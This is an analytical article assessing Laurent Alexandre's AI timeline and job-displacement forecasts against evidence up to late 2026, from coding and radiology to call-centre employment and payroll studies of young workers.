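He added that superintelligence would arrive during the next president's term. That term runs from 2027 to 2032, so his own forecast now roughly matched the date he had attributed to Altman three years earlier.

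| Date said | Wording | Threshold | Year forecast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2017 | Not for several centuries | Strong AI, which is conscious | None | Hundreds |
| 2017 | Not before 2030, probably decades | As versatile as the human brain | 2030 or later | 13 or more |
| June 2023 | Probably only a few years away | AGI, better than people in every dimension | None | "A few" |
| About early 2024 | A thousand to two thousand days at most | AI overtakes the human brain | Late 2026 to mid-2029 | About 3 to 5½ |
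| Jan 2025 | Within a decade | Human intelligence is a thousandth of AI's | By 2035 | Up to 10 |
| 2026 | AI "should" exceed nearly all humans (summary: "will" exceed all) | Intelligence of nearly all, or all, humans | 2027 | About 1 |
| 2026 | During the next president's term | Superintelligence | 2027 to 2032 | About 1 to 6 |

Alexandre's forecast of several centuries was for a conscious machine, while his forecast of one year was for AGI, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much he changed his mind. His definition of AGI, given in a 2023 talk, leaves out consciousness. In the same talk, he admired ChatGPT's arguments that it was not conscious.

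The fairer comparison is with the forecast that Worldcrunch reported from his 2017 book, about AI as versatile as the human brain. That standard is similar to being better "in every dimension", which is if anything harder to meet. On that comparison, he had shortened his timeline from probably decades to a few years by June 2023.

Since then the expected date has hardly moved. The year 2027 lies inside the range he gave in early 2024, so most of the later drop in "years ahead" comes from time passing. The threshold may even have become easier to meet, since exceeding nearly all humans is less demanding than exceeding them in every dimension. By his own figures, GPT-4 had already passed nearly all French people in verbal IQ in 2023, so the 2027 forecast is only about the future if he means something broader than an IQ test.

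### His reasons for moving

Alexandre's main evidence at the 2023 conference was GPT-4's improvement over its predecessor. He said GPT-3 had scored among the worst 10% of candidates in the American bar exam, and GPT-4 among the best 10%. He saw the same jump in medicine. This was a good reason to revise his view, because he had expected AI to lack breadth for years, and one program had now improved sharply in two unrelated professions. However, exams test only a small part of professional work. In the new edition he also acknowledged that when ChatGPT doesn't know a subject, it makes things up "with disconcerting aplomb".

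By 2026 he thought this fault was disappearing. He also pointed to mathematicians who had been sure AI would never solve high-level problems and were now finding that it could surpass them. He added that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, were changing how managers work.

He also relied on predictions by technology executives. In 2023 he repeated a forecast by the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that by 2032 language models would have a million times the intelligence of GPT-4, and one by Bill Gates that by 2025 AI would be teaching children to read in place of teachers. These people know the technology well, but most of them also sell it. Alexandre did question executives' motives when they argued for slowing down, saying in the early 2024 interview that many supporters of a pause, including Elon Musk, had fallen behind and wanted time to catch up. He did not apply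 the same suspicion to forecasts of rapid progress.

### Doctors

Before ChatGPT, Alexandre had told Le Quotidien du Médecin that AI did not threaten medicine, and he had thought general practitioners safe because AI lacked their breadth. In June 2023 he told the conference that GPT-4 was better than the vast majority of the world's doctors, even at extremely complicated diagnoses such as the clinical cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Those cases can involve any part of the body, so they require the breadth he had thought AI lacked. He was also no longer sure that doctors would remain kinder than AI, and cited an American study that found GPT-3 twice as empathetic as doctors. In his article that year he estimated that he knew about a millionth of medical knowledge and concluded that only machines could deal with the rest.

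In 2026 he said only that AI already treats patients better than doctors do "dans certains domaines" (in some areas). This looks like a retreat from "the vast majority of doctors", but he may have been claiming more about a smaller part of medicine, since treating a patient involves more than diagnosing a written case. He still did not say when doctors would lose their work.

### Other forecasters

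Alexandre's dates were not extreme by the standards of the AI industry. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) reported Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, and smarter than all humans within five years. Alexandre's forecast of a thousand to two thousand days, made around the same time, was more cautious about when AI would overtake individual people. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in Paris in 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 a model would be able to do everything a human can, at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields. An interviewer reminded him of this in a 2026 conversation transcribed by A Letter a Day.

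Alexandre's forecast had moved earlier, and in 2026 he held to 2027, but the group behind AI 2027 moved its forecast later. AI 2027 is a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, which Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) discuss among recent work on the risks of AI. According to JLW Newsletter's *AGI Forecasting*, the group's median forecast for AGI had slipped from 2027 to 2030 by January 2026, because companies had put autonomous agents to work more slowly in 2025 than the group expected. The newsletter gets the project's launch date wrong by about a year, so its account of how quickly the forecast slipped is unreliable.

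By late November 2026, Musk was saying that superintelligence had already arrived. Yann LeCun, whose predicted dates Alexandre had borrowed in 2017, disagreed. *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* reports that LeCun considers general intelligence still out of reach and thinks large language models will not be enough to achieve it. In his view, machines will first have to learn how the physical world works.

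## How the forecasts compare with what followed

A forecast that AI will replace a group of workers contains three claims: AI will be able to do the work, employers will use it, and the jobs will then disappear. Alexandre seldom separated them, which was the point of Carrère-Gée's 2017 complaint about the speed at which technology spreads. By December 2026, AI could do much more than he had expected before ChatGPT, firms were using it unevenly, and job losses were small outside a few groups of workers.

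| Forecast | Can AI do it? | Is it used for it? | Have jobs gone? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre coding does not hold out beyond 2025 | Yes | Yes | Firms hire fewer beginners | Partly met |
| AI codes better and faster than average coders by late 2031 | Probably | Yes | No collapse | Not yet due, running early |
| AI is more reliable than ordinary radiologists by 2027, and surpasses the best before 2030 | On some kinds of image | As an aid | No | Not yet due |
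| Orthodontists disappear by 2030 | In part | In part | No | Not yet due |
| Chatbots replace call centres (no date) | Many calls | Yes | About 5% worldwide | Partly met |
| No large-scale use of versatile robots before 2030 | No | No | No | Not yet due, holding |
| AI less versatile than the brain until at least 2030 | Depends on the test | – | – | Not yet due, in doubt |
| AI does not beat people at decisions with little data for decades | Disputed | – | – | Not yet due, but he dropped it in 2023 |
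| GPT-5 causes a social crisis as it spreads | – | Yes | No crisis | Missed |
| AI exceeds nearly all humans in 2027 | Depends on the test | – | – | Not yet due |
| Everyone who does not complement AI is unemployed or subsidised by 2050 | – | – | No | Not yet due |

### Coding

Alexandre's 2016 statement on coding gave two dates, 2025 for mediocre coders and 2031 for average ones. The later forecast will probably come true early. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a project's maintainers would accept AI-written changes. This is a stricter standard than whether the code runs, because working code can still be clumsy or hard to maintain. Anthropic reported in November that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%. Maintainers also turn down plenty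 of human work, so a score of about half doesn't put AI below the average programmer.

AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, including Google DeepMind, but Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes there still needed a human to steer or contribute. These companies build the tools and have strong reasons to use them, so they are probably well ahead of an ordinary firm's IT department in using them.

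The evidence on jobs is less clear. ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than in January 2018. AI could not yet complete much programming work by itself, so other causes must explain most of the fall. In 2025, a Stanford team using ADP's records found a substantial decline in the employment of early-career developers.

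The 2025 forecast is only partly met. It was about mediocre coders, but the payroll data group workers by age, not by programming ability. The Stanford team also found that firms in exposed occupations had mainly cut hiring, so a weak programmer who already had a job in 2022 may well still have it.

### Radiology

Neither radiology date has arrived, although the earlier one, for ordinary radiologists, is only weeks or months away. Whether the forecasts come true depends on what counts as surpassing radiologists. According to the Assemblée nationale text, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer told the rapporteurs in 2016 that algorithms could find patterns in certain kinds of image faster and more accurately than experts, and that doctors mostly used such programs to help with diagnosis. If beating radiologists on one kind of scan is enough, Alexandre's forecast was already close to true when he made it, so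 it is only interesting as a claim about the whole range of their work.

Datta and colleagues (2025) tried something nearer to that in *Radiology's Last Exam*, using 50 difficult cases from several types of imaging. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly and trainees 45%. The best of five general-purpose AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30%. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so the gap has probably narrowed. The cases were also harder than a radiologist's normal work.

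The profession has kept growing. In the French government inspectors' report *Pertinence et efficience des dépenses de radiologie*, Amghar, Bras and colleagues (2025) counted 9,140 radiologists practising in France in 2024. Institut Sapiens, a think tank that Alexandre helped to launch, gives the same figure for 2023 in *La radiologie au cœur de la santé de demain* (2025), up from 8,000 in 2010. It still describes a shortage, because the number of radiologists per elderly person fell by 15.9%. Alexandre had expected radiologists to stay, so these figures count only against his harsher remark that the specialties would probably not survive.

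### Call centres

The 2017 L'Obs profile said conversational robots would "probably" replace call centres, but gave no date. Call-centre employment did start to fall after ChatGPT's release. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight.

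Revelio Labs also compared call-centre employment in middle-income countries with other office and administrative work. The two used to move in step, but after ChatGPT's release call-centre employment stalled or fell while the rest of white-collar work kept growing. A general slump would have hit both, so the comparison makes AI a more plausible cause, though it can't rule out changes specific to the call-centre industry.

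Contact centres and related business services are still hiring in the Philippines, one of the places where job losses from AI should be worst. They added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to national industry association figures that the economist J.C. Punongbayan cites in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Punongbayan cautions that firms can cut some posts while adding others, and that they might have hired more without AI.

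The two sets of numbers may reflect the same change. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in high-income countries, and cheaper translation and better software may make it easier to send the remaining calls abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade between countries "when language can be traded more seamlessly". AI's faults may also protect some jobs. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions companies that dismissed their call-centre staff and rehired them soon after.

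Punongbayan also cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance let customer-support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the least experienced gaining most. This finding is evidence against Alexandre's expectation that AI would raise the value of the most able. But a firm whose workers are 15% more productive needs fewer of them unless it finds more customers, so a worker can complement AI in Alexandre's sense and still lose the job.

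### Robots and brain implants

Alexandre's caution about versatile robots has proved justified. At a National Assembly hearing in April 2026, Laure Baquero, who runs forecasts at Unédic, the French unemployment insurance body, said that AI would not affect some jobs, including manual jobs and those involving physical contact. The economist Axelle Arquié expected robotics to reach blue-collar work only in the longer term. Alexandre's 2023 forecast of cheap, AI-driven robots now looks premature.

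Alexandre also predicted in 2018 that brain-computer interfaces would radically speed up AI within twenty years. That forecast runs until 2038, but AI's progress up to 2026 has not depended on such interfaces.

### General intelligence and the 2027 forecast

Alexandre's forecast that AI should exceed nearly all humans in 2027 can look fulfilled or far off, depending on the test.

The strongest evidence for Alexandre's forecasts comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely any efficient method can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed it that month in *The Mathocalypse*. In November AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Almost no human could have produced either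 proof. By the end of 2026, AI had passed the test of human-level ability, if that test is solving hard problems with definite answers.

The results were different when Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models office tasks from its own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and graded the output by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

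A computer can check a formal proof, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a research report makes the right point. Such checks make AI systems easier to train and test, which probably explains much of the difference between their results in mathematics and on office tasks.

However, Epoch's result doesn't refute the 2027 forecast. Epoch's staff are specialists, and most people would also fall short of the standard they have to meet, so AI could be better than nearly all humans at Epoch's work and still worse than the people Epoch employs. The same may be true in many professions. Alexandre would then be right about "nearly all humans", but we couldn't infer much about jobs from that, because AI would not yet match the people who do them.

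His 2017 forecast that AI would not approach the brain's versatility before 2030 presents the same difficulty. One model already has the range, since it can write software, prove theorems and discuss a medical case, but it is not yet reliable across those subjects.

### Job losses across the economy

Alexandre's clearest error on employment was his 2023 forecast that GPT-5 would cause a social crisis as soon as it spread. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has since replaced it with stronger models, but no such crisis followed.

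*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study based on ADP payrolls, provides the best-known evidence that AI has affected employment. It followed a fixed set of American firms, which together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after November 2022, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15% on the same measure.

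Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly used AI to assist with their work.

This last finding supports Alexandre's distinction between workers whom AI complements and workers whom it replaces. It gives less support to his view that intelligence determines which group a worker falls into, since a 24-year-old accountant is presumably about as intelligent as a 45-year-old one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace written knowledge, which is mostly what beginners bring from their studies, more easily than what people learn on the job. If so, experience protects workers more than IQ does, and beginners can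 gain experience if someone hires them.

The 19% figure may overstate AI's role. Part of the gap predates ChatGPT, and it shrinks once the researchers account for education and is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But the gap persists when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The team's summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, describes these as patterns that do not establish cause.

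For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to administrative records. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates ruled out effects larger than 1%. However, the surveys came before capable AI agents, and workers' earnings are weak evidence of the effect on people whom firms never hired. A June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and changes in American employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times.

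### The French evidence

On 8 April 2026, the day after Alexandre appeared before the National Assembly's mission on education, three economists gave evidence to the Assembly's social affairs committee. They were much more hesitant than Alexandre is in his forecasts (Assemblée nationale, *Effets structurels prévisibles de l’intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l’emploi*, 2026). Simon Bunel, of the École normale supérieure and the Banque de France, said that estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI ranged from 5% to 60%, and that exposure was not the same as job losses. In his own research on AI from before 2021, firms that adopted it cut the jobs it targeted and added others.

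Baquero thought firms had not yet gained much productivity from generative AI, because employees had taken it up on their own and few organisations had deployed it throughout. Arquié said only a third of American companies had even piloted AI agents. This slow adoption can explain why employment has remained stable despite strong AI models, and it means that the stability may not last. Bunel thought the delay itself was dangerous, since French firms that adopt AI late could lose business to competitors that use it.

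Arquié, who works at the research centre CEPII and co-founded an observatory of threatened and emerging jobs, takes the possibility of a large shock more seriously than Bunel does. She and Aurélien Duthoit examined 923 occupations and found that deep specialist knowledge, which used to protect doctors and lawyers, no longer protects all their tasks. In a September 2026 interview with Élucid, *L'IA menace déjà le travail et les diplômes*, she warned of "une forme de génération perdue" (a kind of lost generation) if the junior posts in which graduates learn their profession disappear. She pointed to a survey of France's selective *grandes écoles* in which the employment rate of recent graduates had dropped by five points. The drop probably has several causes. She tentatively put any massive effect four to five years away, and thought AI was partly a pretext for the layoffs that companies already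 blame on it.

Arquié's remark that "le diplôme ne protège plus" (a degree no longer protects) is similar to the argument of Alexandre's *Ne faites plus d'études*. But it doesn't support his advice to skip university, because someone who leaves school at eighteen also needs an employer willing to take on beginners. The two agree more closely on basic income, which Arquié told the committee could leave workers begging from the owners of capital. She proposed sharing that ownership, and doubted that training would be enough.

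Sam Altman, whose forecasts Alexandre had relied on, has since admitted that he was wrong about how fast AI would cause mass job cuts, especially among white-collar workers (Baba Aissa, *« Je suis ravi de m'être trompé »*, May 2026). He said he was delighted to have been wrong.

### Unemployed or unemployable

None of these studies identifies a group of people who have become unemployable. Showing that would require following the same people for years and finding that no employer would hire them at any ordinary wage, even after retraining, because machines did all the work they were able to do. The Stanford data cover jobs at a set of firms and don't show what happened to the young people those firms turned away. Some of them may have found work in occupations less exposed to AI, where employment for their age group grew.

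Revelio Labs' data come closest to testing the "useless class" forecast, because they track where call-centre workers in middle-income countries go next. Of those who move, 10.8% reach technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half remain employed in other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less money. The figures leave out people who stopped working altogether, the group in which a "useless class" would first appear.
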